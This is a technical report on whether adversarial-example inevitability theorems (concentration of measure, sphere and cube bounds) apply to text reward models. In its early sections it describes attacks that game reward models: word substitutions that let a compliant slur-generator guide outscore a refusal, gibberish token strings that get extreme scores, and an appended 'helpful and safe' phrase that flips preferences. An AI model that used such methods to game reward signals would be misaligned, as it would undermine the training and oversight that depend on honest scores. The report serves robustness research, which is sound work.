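# Do the theorems that make adversarial examples inevitable for images also hold for text reward models?

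## Adversarial examples, reward models and the three assumptions

An adversarial example is an input, found by search or made by altering another input, that causes a machine-learning model to give a wrong output. Researchers first demonstrated such inputs in 2013 on classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical case, in which a classifier correctly labels a photograph "ox" but outputs "traffic light" after a change to the pixel values that leaves the ox easy to recognize. The change adds faint noise to the smooth sky if every pixel may shift a little, but the noise is hidden in the grass if only a few pixels may change.

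Text models have the same weakness. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports an attack on a reward model, which is trained on human or AI preferences to give a prompt and response a single score. In one example, the prompt asks for a guide to building a generator of racial slurs. The preferred response is a refusal, and the rejected response complies in eight steps. The attack replaced words in the rejected response from step six onward. Candidate words came from a language model that fills in blanked-out words, and a search kept the replacements that raised the score. After 195 replacements, the compliant response outscored the refusal, with its first five steps unchanged.

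Defences against the image attacks kept failing, and from 2018 on several groups asked whether failure was inevitable. They proved theorems showing that, under certain conditions, any classifier that makes some errors has an error close to almost every input. Whether these theorems apply to the slur-generator case depends on their assumptions and on what counts as an error for a model that outputs a score.

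### How a reward model gets its scores

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one of which a person or an AI judge preferred. The model is usually a language model with its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, swapped for a layer that outputs one number. Call that number r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns the difference of two scores into a probability:

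P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, a lead of 2 gives 88, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99. Training adjusts the model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). This is algebraically the same as the loss that Tamber and colleagues call a binary softmax cross-entropy, the standard objective for reward models. Where annotators had also graded the strength of a preference from 1 to 3, Tamber and colleagues gave stronger preferences more weight.

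The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the loss, so a score of +17 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n, they draw n responses from a language model and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the language model itself, called the policy, to produce responses with higher scores. Most RLHF set-ups subtract a penalty for the KL divergence between the policy during training and the policy at the start. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Both uses favor high-scoring responses whether or not they deserve their scores, which is why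 Tamber and colleagues treat the policy as an adversary of the reward model.

### What the theorems state, and what they need

The theorems share a few terms. The error region is the set of inputs on which the model's output is wrong. The base error rate is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution falls in the error region without an adversary changing it. An adversary's budget is the largest distance it may move an input. The expansion of a set consists of the set and every point within that distance of it. The adversarial risk is the probability that a random input falls in the expansion of the error region.

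Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, give the most general version. If the inputs have a property known as concentration of measure, then any classifier with a constant base error rate, say 1 per cent, has an adversarial risk close to 100 per cent, even when the adversary can move an input only a small fraction of the typical distance between two inputs. This holds regardless of the classifier's architecture, its training method or the shape of its error region. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, give figures for strings of random bits. With 10,000 bits, two random strings differ in about 5,000 places, but changing about 117 well-chosen bits is enough to raise a 1 per cent error rate to 50 per cent. Both results show only that an error exists nearby, and finding it may be computationally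 infeasible.

The result depends on three assumptions. One is that the input distribution has concentration of measure, which means that expanding any set with at least half the probability produces a set with nearly all of it, even when the budget is small compared with typical distances between inputs. Proofs often get this from an isoperimetric inequality, which is a lower bound on how much any set of a given size grows when expanded; the section on spheres and cubes explains the argument. A distribution can easily lack this property. Suppose half the inputs sit in one tight clump and half in another, farther away than the budget. Expanding a set that covers one clump then adds no probability, and if all of a classifier's errors lie in that clump, no change within the budget can turn an input from the other clump into an error. The property does hold for any product distribution under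 Hamming distance. In a product distribution, each coordinate, such as each token of a text, is drawn independently of the others, and Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Diochnos and colleagues noted that the bounds proved by then did not cover the distributions that generate images, voices or other data of practical interest.

The theorems also need a distance, fixed in advance, that defines which changes are small. They don't require a small change to leave the correct label or score unchanged. For images, the distance is a proxy for visual similarity, and a fairly good one when only small changes are allowed. For text, the natural requirement is that a change keeps the text within its meaning class, a set of texts that have the same meaning and therefore the same true quality. The number of altered tokens is a poor proxy for this,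 because changing a single token can change the meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve it while replacing nearly every word.

The last assumption is that the base error rate is above zero. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task where this can be checked exactly. The task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One simple network, trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, made no errors anywhere on either sphere, so it had no adversarial examples. When the same network was trained on only a million points, it still made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but it did have adversarial examples. Its base error rate was above zero but far too low for sampling to detect.

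The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues seems to hold without this last assumption. They assume that no class is packed too densely into a small part of the space, and they consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space. Most points of that class are then either misclassified or within a short distance of a point that the classifier assigns to another class, even if the classifier is never wrong. This doesn't contradict Gilmer and colleagues' result on spheres, because the two groups define a successful attack differently.

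### Three definitions of a successful attack

Diochnos and colleagues sorted the definitions of adversarial examples by what each compares with the model's output on the altered input. The error-region definition uses the true label of the altered input, so an attack succeeds when the model gets that input wrong. The prediction-change definition uses the model's output on the original input. The corrupted-instance definition uses the true label of the original, because it treats the altered input as a damaged copy from which the model should recover the original. Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error-region definition, while Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition.

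The three agree whenever the model classified the original input correctly and the alteration doesn't change the true label. The ox example meets both conditions. An edit to text can break the second. For a model that marks statements as correct or incorrect, inserting "not" into "Whales are mammals" changes the true label from correct to incorrect.

| Alteration and output | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
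|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on the ox; output goes from "ox" to "traffic light" | success | success | success |
| "Not" inserted; output goes from "correct" to "incorrect" | no success | success | success |
| "Not" inserted; output stays "correct" | success | no success | no success |
| Stray space inserted; output is "incorrect" before and after | success | no success | success |

Two of the definitions classify the second row as a failure, although the model behaves correctly, and the third as robust, although the model misses a negation. A reward model has to respond to "not", so for text, a theorem about prediction changes would partly describe correct behavior.

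The gap between changing a rule's answer and finding an input it gets wrong can be large even in very simple problems. Diochnos and colleagues study rules of the form "answer yes only if all the bits on this list are 1". Suppose the true list has 2 bits and the learned list has those 2 plus 18 irrelevant bits. Changing the learned rule's answer on a random string takes about 10 bit flips on average, so the rule looks robust. But reaching a string it gets wrong takes only about one flip, because the rule answers "no" almost everywhere, including on nearly every string whose 2 relevant bits are both 1.

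For this reason they recommend the error-region definition, which this report uses from here on unless it names another. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that experimenters usually cannot measure errors under this definition, because altered inputs come without labels. They therefore tend to use one of the other definitions and assume that the alteration did not change the correct answer. For images, that assumption carries little risk. In the slur-generator case, Tamber and colleagues count a success because the edited response outscores the refusal, which assumes that the edited response is still the worse of the two. That seems right, since five harmful steps remain. But the edited ending also contains a garbled remark that such content is not allowed, so some of the rise in score may be deserved. Tamber and colleagues concede a similar problem in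 their single-substitution tests, where many of the words that raise the score may fit their context perfectly well.

### What counts as wrong when the output is a score

A reward model outputs a number, not a label that is right or wrong like a classifier's, so somebody has to decide which numbers are errors. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that their theorem works for any undesired event in place of a misclassification, so it doesn't settle that choice. Two choices matter for reward models.

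The first is misranking, where the model gives the worse of two responses to a prompt the higher score. This fits how reward models are trained and benchmarked, and it needs no absolute scale. The base error rate is the share of pairs from a stated source that the model ranks wrongly. Tamber and colleagues use this error in their word-replacement attacks. So does *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which starts from pairs the model ranks correctly and counts how often the preference flips after a rewording, or after someone appends a phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the losing response.

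For misranking, the input is a prompt and a pair of responses, and a theorem about such inputs lets the adversary make its limited changes to any part of them, including the prompt and the better response. Real attacks usually edit only the worse response. To cover that case, the prompt and the better response have to be held fixed, and the relevant error rate is how often the model would misrank a random worse response against them. That rate could be zero for an easy prompt with a good reference answer, even if the average over all prompts is well above zero.

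The other choice is overrating, where the score exceeds what the response deserves by more than a chosen margin. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so what a response deserves must be defined relative to something, which can be a reference answer to the same prompt. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The target was a reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Reference answers written by GPT-5 averaged +17.48. Two variants of a search guided only by the model's scores produced meaningless strings of tokens that averaged +33.64 and +43.78. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the larger gap corresponds to odds of more than 200 billion to one that a judge would prefer the gibberish to the reference answer.

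These strings were not made by altering an original, so there is no earlier output or original label to compare them with. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions therefore do not apply, and only the error-region definition can classify the strings as adversarial examples. Best-of-n and RLHF both select for high scores, so they favor responses that the reward model overrates, whereas a bad response with a low score does no harm to either.

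The base error rate for overrating depends heavily on the source of the texts and on the margin. Zhang and colleagues also scored sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random. These averaged −3.42, and none scored above its reference answer, so errors of the kind their search found appear to be rare among random sequences. A wider margin makes such errors rarer still. If the probability of exceeding the margin is exactly zero, there is no error region for the theorems to expand.

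## Spheres and cubes, where the theorems are proved

A theorem about every possible classifier has to cover error regions of every shape. This is manageable on a sphere because mathematicians know which shape grows least when expanded. The two-sphere task of Gilmer and colleagues, whose paper first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, illustrates the argument. Its points come uniformly from spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, so a rule that checks whether a point lies more than 1.15 from the origin makes no errors.

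### Error rate and distance on the two spheres

The main experiment used an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new random points. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by moving a point in small steps that increased the network's loss. They rescaled the point to its original radius after each step, so it stayed on its sphere and its true label never changed. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The same search found no errors in fully trained networks when the task had 90 dimensions or fewer.

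The simpler network from the previous section, which was perfect with unlimited data but not with a million points, shows how such accuracy can coexist with errors. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, one per axis, and it is perfect only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the coefficients were outside that range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the coefficients that are too high and those that are too low cancel out, and the network classifies the point correctly. It misclassifies a point that lies mostly along one bad axis, but random sampling practically never produces such a point. Even when the network started from a perfect setting, 1,000 more training steps brought errors back, because training lowers the average loss and doesn't necessarily keep the number of errors at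 zero.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved how far away the errors can be. Let μ be the error rate on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions. The mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The proof rests on an isoperimetric inequality. Among all error regions of a given size, the one that leaves the other points farthest away on average is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In high dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point is close to normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap holding 1 per cent of the sphere in 500 dimensions therefore begins only 2.33/√500, or 0.10, above the equator. Since nearly all points lie close to the equator too, they are all close to the cap.

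Reducing the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error very slowly. For that distance to roughly double, from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

The formula gives an upper bound on the mean distance, and a network whose errors were scattered over the sphere could fall far below it. To check, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three architectures and training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the mean distance was close to the bound, both for the simple network and for one with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. On this task, rearranging the errors would therefore have helped little, and a defence had to reduce their number. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) uses the same cap as the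 optimum when evaluating its own method on the two spheres.

The number can be reduced to zero or nearly zero here. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method for building a classifier that is near-perfect on this task even under attack. It also notes that a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, fails. Two random points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere and one on the inner sphere are typically only 1.64 apart, so the training point closest to a point on the outer sphere usually has the wrong label.

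### The sphere theorem, step by step

Shafahi and colleagues start from the size of a class rather than an error rate. Suppose the points of class c lie on the unit sphere in n dimensions, and let V_c be the highest density of the class divided by the density of the uniform distribution. V_c is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole sphere and 2 for one spread evenly over half of it. Take any classifier that labels at most half of the sphere as c, and let ε be the budget, measured as an angle in radians. The proof has five steps.

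1. Let R be the region that the classifier labels c. The rest of the sphere, R′, covers at least half of it.
2. By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, the expansion of a set that covers at least half of the sphere is at least as large as the expansion of a half-sphere.
3. A half-sphere together with all points within ε of it covers at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere. This bound comes from Milman and Schechtman.
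4. Call a point safe if the classifier labels it c and no point with a different label lies within ε. Safe points are exactly those outside the expansion of R′, so they cover at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
5. No region holds more than V_c times as much of the class as it would under the uniform distribution. A random point of class c is therefore safe with probability at most V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

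With 1,001 dimensions and a maximum perturbation of 0.1 radian, the exponent is −5, and at most 0.0042 · V_c of the points in a class are safe. For a class as dense as the uniform distribution, at least about 99.6 per cent of points are either misclassified or within 0.1 radian of a point with another label. That distance is short compared with the roughly 1.57 radians (a right angle) that typically separate two random points.

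That example is a little artificial, because if a class covers the whole sphere, any classifier that gives it only half the space must misclassify half its points. A class spread evenly over one hemisphere is a better test. The figure is then 99.2 per cent, even for a classifier that gets every point right.

The guarantee disappears if the class is dense enough. At 1,001 dimensions and a perturbation budget of 0.1 radian, the bound on the fraction of safe points reaches 1 when V_c is 237. Doubling the budget to 0.2 radian raises the V_c needed to about 770 million, because the budget is squared in the exponent. The theorem therefore guarantees adversarial examples for a class only when V_c is below a threshold that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

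### The cube and the peak density U_c

An image with n pixel values, each scaled to between 0 and 1, is a point in an n-dimensional cube rather than on a sphere. The shape that expands least in a cube depends on the volume and the budget, so Shafahi and colleagues transfer a result from the Gaussian distribution. Of all sets with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) expands least.

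To transfer it, draw a vector of independent standard normal numbers and apply Φ to each. The result is a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so two Gaussian points at distance t land at most 0.4t apart. Any set that fills at least half of the cube therefore has an expansion that fills at least Φ(2.5ε) of it, where ε is now an ordinary straight-line distance. The remaining steps are the same as on the sphere. If U_c is the peak density of the class relative to uniform, the share of safe points is at most

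U_c · (1 − Φ(2.5ε)), which is less than U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The paper prints this simplified version with 2π in the exponent, which is twice what its own lemma supports.

For a uniform class, 99.4 per cent of points are misclassified or within distance 1 of a point with another label, whatever the size of the image, because the formula does not include the number of dimensions. Distance 1 is small in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, enough for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, where two random points are typically 22.6 apart.

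The guarantee now depends on U_c, which can be enormous even for ordinary-looking classes. Suppose one class consists of dark images, with every pixel value drawn uniformly from the lower half of its range, and another consists of bright images drawn from the upper half. Each class fills 1/2ⁿ of the cube, so U_c is 2ⁿ, which is about 10⁹²⁵ for 3,072 dimensions. The theorem then gives no guarantee until the budget reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points of the cube. A classifier that checks whether the average brightness is above one half is robust on these classes. It gets every image right, and an attacker has to move a typical image by about 13.9 to change its answer, which is more than the typical distance of 11.3 between two dark images.

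High dimension alone therefore doesn't make a class vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which every pixel of an image becomes a block of b by b identical pixels. They prove that the budget needed to fool every classifier grows by exactly the factor b, as does the length of the image vectors. The budget stays the same relative to that length because U_c rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. The concentration of real image classes has to be measured, which the next section covers.

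The theorem's guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. Many experiments let an attacker change every pixel, but each by no more than a small amount such as 0.03. Under this rule, the theorem guarantees little on the cube. For example, suppose a classifier looks at only one pixel and splits the cube where that pixel equals one half. Expanding either half by 0.03 adds only 3 per cent of the cube's volume, almost exactly the growth the theorem guarantees. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the weakness is real and not a defect of the proof, although a stronger bound is available for a class that occupies very little of the cube. They also prove a version for attacks that change a limited number of pixels by any amount, which corresponds to changing a limited number of tokens in text.

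### Data made from Gaussian noise

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) drop the assumption that classes are spread out in the space of images. They assume instead that each image is g(z), where z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers and g is a smooth function, like an image generator. Smooth means that a small change in z causes only a small change in g(z). In the simplest case, the image moves at most L times as far as z does, for some constant L.

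If no label covers more than half of the probability, the Gaussian inequality implies that a random image has a probability of at least 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2) of lying within η of an image with a different label. At η = 2L this bound is 83 per cent. The altered image is itself an output of g, so it is the kind of data the classifier is meant to handle. If L is 1 and the images are scaled to a typical length of √d, a change of 2L is 20 per cent of an image's length for d = 100 and 2 per cent for d = 10,000.

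The result holds for any function from images to labels, including human judgement. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small changes can fool people too, or natural images do not come from a smooth function of many independent Gaussian variables. They lean towards using this as a constraint on models of images. They also concede that their bounds are on the size of a change, and that how visible it is to a person is much harder to quantify.

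*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) uses one condition, called a transportation-cost inequality, to cover the sphere, the cube and the Gaussian generator. A distribution P meets it if P can be turned into any other distribution Q by moving probability a root-mean-square distance of at most σ · √(2 · KL(Q, P)), where KL is the KL divergence of Q from P and σ is a constant that acts as a noise level. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction meets the condition, and so does the uniform distribution on a sphere of radius r, with σ = r/√(n − 1).

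The condition leads to adversarial examples by a short argument known as Marton's blow-up lemma. Let P be the distribution of one class, and let e be the classifier's error rate on it. Restricting P to the error region gives a distribution whose KL divergence from P is exactly ln(1/e), so the cost of moving P there is at most σ · √(2 ln(1/e)). Now let a be the probability of the points farther than ε from any error. Restricting P to those points costs at most σ · √(2 ln(1/a)). Moving probability from the distant points to the errors must cost at least ε, and going by way of P cannot be cheaper than going directly. Hence

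ε ≤ σ · √(2 ln(1/e)) + σ · √(2 ln(1/a))

On the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, with an error rate of 1 per cent and a also 1 per cent, each term is 0.136. A budget of 0.27 therefore puts 99 per cent of points within reach of an error. The worst case on the sphere is a cap, which needs a budget of only about 0.21, so the method's generality makes its figure roughly 30 per cent too large.

### The general theorem and its proof

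The theorem by Mahloujifar and colleagues assumes even less about the input distribution, using only its concentration function, α(b). Among all sets that hold at least half of the probability, α(b) is the largest probability that can remain outside a set after it is expanded by b. In a concentrated space, α(b) is close to zero even when b is small.

Theorem 3.2 of the paper has two parts. Let e be the base error rate.

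- If e is greater than α(b₁), then the adversarial risk at budget b₁ is more than one half.
- If in addition α(b₂) is at most γ, then the adversarial risk at budget b₁ + b₂ is at least 1 − γ.

The proof of part 1 is by contradiction. Let E be the error region, with probability e, and suppose that its expansion by b₁ has probability at most 1/2. Then the set S of all points outside that expansion has probability at least 1/2. By the definition of α, the expansion of S by b₁ has probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − e. The probabilities of E and the expansion of S therefore sum to more than 1, so the two sets overlap. This means some error x lies within b₁ of a point y in S. But then y is in the expansion of E, which contradicts the definition of S.

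The last step uses the symmetry of the distance to get from "x is close to y" to "y is close to x". The attacker needs the second statement because the attack starts at y and ends at x. This step would fail if the distance depended on direction, for example if deleting something counted as a small change and inserting it as a large one.

Part 2 applies the definition again. The expansion of E by b₁ holds more than half of the probability, so expanding it by a further b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂). By the triangle inequality, every point in this second expansion is within b₁ + b₂ of an error. Without the inequality, two small changes in a row might add up to one that exceeds the attacker's limit.

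On the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the half-sphere bound gives α(b) ≤ 0.63 · exp(−249.5b²). With a base error rate of 1 per cent, a budget just above 0.129 raises the adversarial risk past one half, and a further 0.129 raises it to 99 per cent, for a total of about 0.26. Reducing the base error rate by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million, increases that total by only 40 per cent, to 0.36.

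The proof doesn't use coordinates, dimensions or continuous values, so it works in any space with a known bound on α. Mahloujifar and colleagues list several, including spheres, cubes, Gaussians, rotations in n dimensions, the orderings of n objects, and all product distributions under Hamming distance. The bound for product distributions matters most for text, and this report discusses it with token sequences. In all of these spaces, if distances are scaled so that two random points are about 1 apart, α(b) falls at least as fast as exp(−kb²n) for some constant k. If the error rate shrinks more slowly than exponentially as n grows, almost every input is still close to an error.

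### Which results need an error rate

The results use similar geometry but expand different sets. Some expand the error region, which must have positive probability. Others expand the region where the classifier gives other labels, which is large for any classifier that uses more than one label.

| Result | Inputs | Condition on the classifier | What lies nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | uniform on a sphere | base error rate above zero | an input it gets wrong |
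| Dohmatob | a class with a transportation-cost inequality | some errors within the class | a misclassified point of the class |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, Theorem 3.2 | any concentrated distribution | base error rate above α(b₁) | an input it gets wrong |
| Shafahi and colleagues | a class with limited peak density | at most half of the space gets the class's label | an input with another label |
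| Fawzi and colleagues | a smooth function of Gaussian noise | no label covers more than half of the probability | an input with another label |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, appendix | any concentrated distribution | no label covers almost all of the probability | an input with another label |

The results in the lower half of the table apply to perfect classifiers, but they guarantee less than those in the upper half. For example, if two classes are the northern and southern hemispheres of a sphere in 1,001 dimensions, a perfect classifier puts its boundary at the equator, and more than 99 per cent of points lie within 0.1 radian of it. An attacker can move a northern point across the equator, and the classifier will then correctly label it southern. This attack succeeds under both the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions, even though the classifier has made no error.

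Suppose a threshold on the reward model's score divides responses in half. In a concentrated space, most responses would lie close to one on the other side of the threshold, even if the reward model tracked quality perfectly. Only a result about error regions can show that a high score is undeserved, and such a result needs a base error rate.

### The escapes that the theorems leave open

Shafahi and colleagues discuss several ways a classifier might avoid their bounds, one of which is a very large peak density, U_c. If images lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the cube, U_c is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. The two-sphere task is such a case, since each class is a shell with no thickness. A classifier that separates the two classes at radius 1.15 leaves every point 0.15 from the boundary.

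They reply that an attacker can first add a little random noise to each pixel, which gives the surface some thickness. This does make U_c finite, but it can still be far too large. Suppose all but k of the n pixels are constant and the noise is at most 0.1 in either direction. U_c is then at least 5^(n − k). If k is small, the theorem guarantees nothing until the budget reaches about 0.7√n, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube, about 0.4√n.

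Another way around the theorems is to add a "don't know" label. The classifier could then give real labels to a small part of the cube and "don't know" to the rest, so that an attacker might find no wrong label nearby. Shafahi and colleagues object that the attacker can still make the classifier less useful by pushing inputs into the "don't know" region. How much this matters depends on what happens to those inputs. A filter that blocks them would lose some legitimate inputs to such an attack, but would let nothing harmful through.

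A defender might also compress the input before classifying it, for example by storing pixel values more coarsely. The same classes could be harder to attack in fewer dimensions, provided that compression doesn't raise U_c much or reduce accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues consider the accuracy condition harder to meet. Dohmatob instead suggests changing the constraints on the attacker, because limiting the size of a change while allowing unlimited queries to the model may not describe realistic attacks.

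The remaining possible defense is that adversarial examples may be too hard to find in practice, for example because the classifier's output is flat around the input and gives a search no direction to follow, or because the attacker cannot see how the classifier works. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error of a neural network is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. But an attacker only needs an error within the budget, and on the two spheres, 1,000 steps of ordinary gradient search found errors in a network that had passed 20 million random tests.

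## Natural images, where the assumptions were measured

Image classifiers fail under small changes, but the theorems may not explain why. The theorems apply only if images are spread out enough. Even the dark images of the previous section, with every pixel value in the lower half of its range, were too compact for the cube theorem to guarantee anything useful. If photographs are at least that compact, the theorem cannot explain why image classifiers fail, and their failures are not evidence that its conditions hold for other kinds of data.

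### Enlarged digits and small photographs

Networks that classify large images are usually easier to fool than networks that classify small ones, so many researchers suspected that high dimension itself was the cause. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by applying the pixel-block thought experiment from the previous section to MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. They called the enlarged digits "big MNIST".

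The necessary budget grows by exactly the factor b because a classifier for either size can be converted into a classifier for the other. Suppose a budget of ε is enough to fool every classifier of the original digits on some share of images. Any classifier of enlarged digits can classify small digits if they are enlarged first, so a change of length ε fools this combination. Enlarging copies each pixel's change b² times, which multiplies the length of the change by b, so a change of length bε fools the enlarged-digit classifier. Conversely, suppose a budget of bε is enough to fool every classifier of enlarged digits. Any classifier of small digits can classify enlarged ones if each block is first averaged to a single pixel. Averaging shortens a change of length bε to at most ε, so an attack on this combination gives an attack of length at most ε on the small-digit classifier.

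In experiments, networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool as the digit images got larger. The theorem rules out the larger dimension as the cause, so Shafahi and colleagues attribute the effect to weak training. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, removed the effect. The perturbation budget needed for a given success rate then doubled each time the image width doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that these networks were close to the best possible robustness. The doubling is weak evidence for that, because a mediocre classifier that shrank each image first would show it too.

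Shafahi and colleagues also compared the digits at 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Both have ten classes and just over 3,000 dimensions, but the photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the peak density U_c. Neighbouring pixels are less correlated in photographs than in digits, so the photograph classes should be more spread out and have a lower U_c. But they did not measure U_c, and they concede that the exact properties of real image distributions are unknowable.

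### Estimating concentration from samples

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated the lowest adversarial risk that concentration allows for a classifier with a given error rate. For a 5 per cent error rate, for example, this is the probability of the smallest expansion among all sets that hold at least 5 per cent of the images.

Finding this set is difficult because researchers have only a sample of images and there are far too many sets to try. A complicated set could also fit the sample well and fail on new images. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore searched only among simple shapes, for which a sample gives reliable estimates of the share of images in both the set and its expansion. The error region is everything outside T boxes when the attacker may change every pixel by a limited amount, and a union of T balls when the limit is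 on Euclidean distance. They proved that the best value within these families approaches the true one as T grows, if the number of samples grows at least as fast as T⁴.

They placed the boxes around dense clusters of images, reasoning that an error region touching a cluster would quickly cover it when expanded. They ranked the images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, grouped the densest ones into T clusters and drew a box around each. They then adjusted the number of clustered images until the space outside the boxes held the desired share, and measured the expansion on separate test images.

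Apart from sampling error, the expansion of any region found this way is an upper limit on the smallest possible expansion. Finding a region that grows little is therefore good evidence that concentration does not force a high adversarial risk, but failing to find one proves little, because the search may have missed it.

The table compares the regions they found with some of the most robust networks of the time.

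| Dataset and budget | Network's error rate | Network's error rate under attack | Size of region found | Size after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, Euclidean distance 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

In the first row, the network seemed close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration could explain at most 29 of the 53 percentage points. The true gap may be wider, because the networks' figures count only successful attacks, and a stronger attack might find more errors. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable.

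### Half-spaces and the tighter estimates of 2021

Even these limits were much too high. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) tested the box method on Gaussian noise in 784 dimensions, where the correct answer is known. If an attacker may change each coordinate by one standard deviation, the region that grows least from 5 per cent of the points grows to about 26 per cent, whereas the region found with boxes grew to 90 per cent.

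They searched among half-spaces instead, which are the optimal shape for this kind of noise. A half-space contains every image x for which w·x + b ≤ 0, where w assigns a weight to each pixel. Its expansion is easy to calculate because, with a per-pixel limit, the distance from an outside image to the half-space's edge is w·x + b divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Their algorithm finds the directions in which the images vary most, tries several variants of each, and places the cut so that the required share of images falls on one side. On the Gaussian noise, it found a region that grew from 5.2 to 26.4 per cent, close to the correct answer.

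An example shows why a half-space of images can grow so little. If all the weights are equal, the half-space contains every image whose average brightness is below some threshold. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can change the average by at most 8/255, about 3 per cent of the full range, so the expansion adds only images that were just above the threshold.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the best half-space grew from 5.2 to only 6.3 per cent, whereas the box method's region had grown from 5.9 to 18.1 per cent. When the perturbation limit was doubled to 16/255, the half-space grew to 7.3 per cent. On MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3, a region of 1.25 per cent grew to 1.75 per cent, so the network in the first row of the table was not close to the limit set by concentration. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important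 cause of vulnerability on these benchmarks.

On CIFAR-10, a classifier could in principle make the same number of errors and be far more robust, whereas in the two-sphere task, rearranging a network's errors would have helped little. But the estimates don't show how to build such a classifier. It would be wrong on every image in the half-space and right on all the others, and Prescott and colleagues note that there may be no training method that can produce it.

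The estimates also provide little information about errors on images that no camera would produce, because the size of an error region counts only natural images. A network can therefore have a low error rate and still misclassify many slightly altered images. Such errors can let an attacker fool the network by making a small change to almost any natural image, even though the distribution of natural images doesn't make this inevitable.

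Trained networks have since become more robust. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same set of attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6 per cent of images correctly without an attack and 75.28 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel by 8/255. Its error rate under attack, about 25 per cent, was less than half that of the 2018 network in the table, but still more than three times what the half-space estimate suggests is possible at a similar base error rate. The gain in robustness also comes with lower accuracy on unattacked images, of which the best ordinary model classifies 99.5 per cent correctly.

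That model is well above average. The 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at this limit, published between 2018 and 2024, averaged 53 per cent accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, the average was 47 per cent with half the per-pixel limit.

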